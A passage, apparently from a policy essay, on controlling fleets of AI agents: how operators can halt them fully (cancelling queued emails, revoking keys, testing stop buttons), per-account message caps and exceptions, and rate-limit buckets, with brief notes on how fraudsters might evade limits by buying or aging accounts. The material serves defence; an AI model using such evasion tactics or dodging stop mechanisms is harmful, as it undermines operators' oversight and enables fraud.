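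The delay before anyone orders a halt usually matters more than the time the halt takes. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, so a halt that took 35 seconds would have made little difference without an earlier alarm. An operator can make the fleet stop automatically when it exceeds its budget or receives an unusual number of complaints.

After an operator stops the model, emails the agents queued may still go out, and programs they launched may keep running. A complete stop has to cancel these and revoke the agents' passwords and keys. Operators should test it on a running fleet, because a stop button that works for one agent may miss the others that agent started. A record of these tests could also help an operator show a court that it took reasonable care.

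### The burden on honest heavy users

A large retailer's customer service agents might also send 169,000 messages a day. Under a cap of 1,000 per account, the retailer would have to ask for an exception. The provider could check the company once and raise its limit, a small burden if the company remains a customer for years. A fraudster who keeps having to replace accounts would need to pass the check for each new one.

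Exceptions favour established companies, though. A start-up with a sudden rush of customers has no track record, and neither does a charity that needs to contact thousands of people after a flood. Waiting a week for a provider to review their requests could seriously harm them. Quick reviews and a right to appeal would help, but providers would need staff to handle them, and fraudsters would request exceptions too.

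People who protect their privacy tend to look suspicious to websites. Mozilla notes that users of VPNs and private browsing already face more puzzles and blocked pages. Anonymous credentials could help them, but Cloudflare warns that websites could use the same technology to demand other kinds of proof. Requiring hardware attestation would exclude people with older devices, and requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude people who use neither.

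Some honest work also comes in bursts. A security team investigating a break-in may need thousands of model calls within an hour and very few for the rest of the month. The team needs a large bucket with a slow refill, but a fraudster whose account will last only an hour also wants a large bucket. A provider can give large buckets to customers with a long record and small ones to new accounts. Fraudsters could respond by buying old accounts or leaving new ones unused for months, which would raise the price of each account and give the provider more time to find it.
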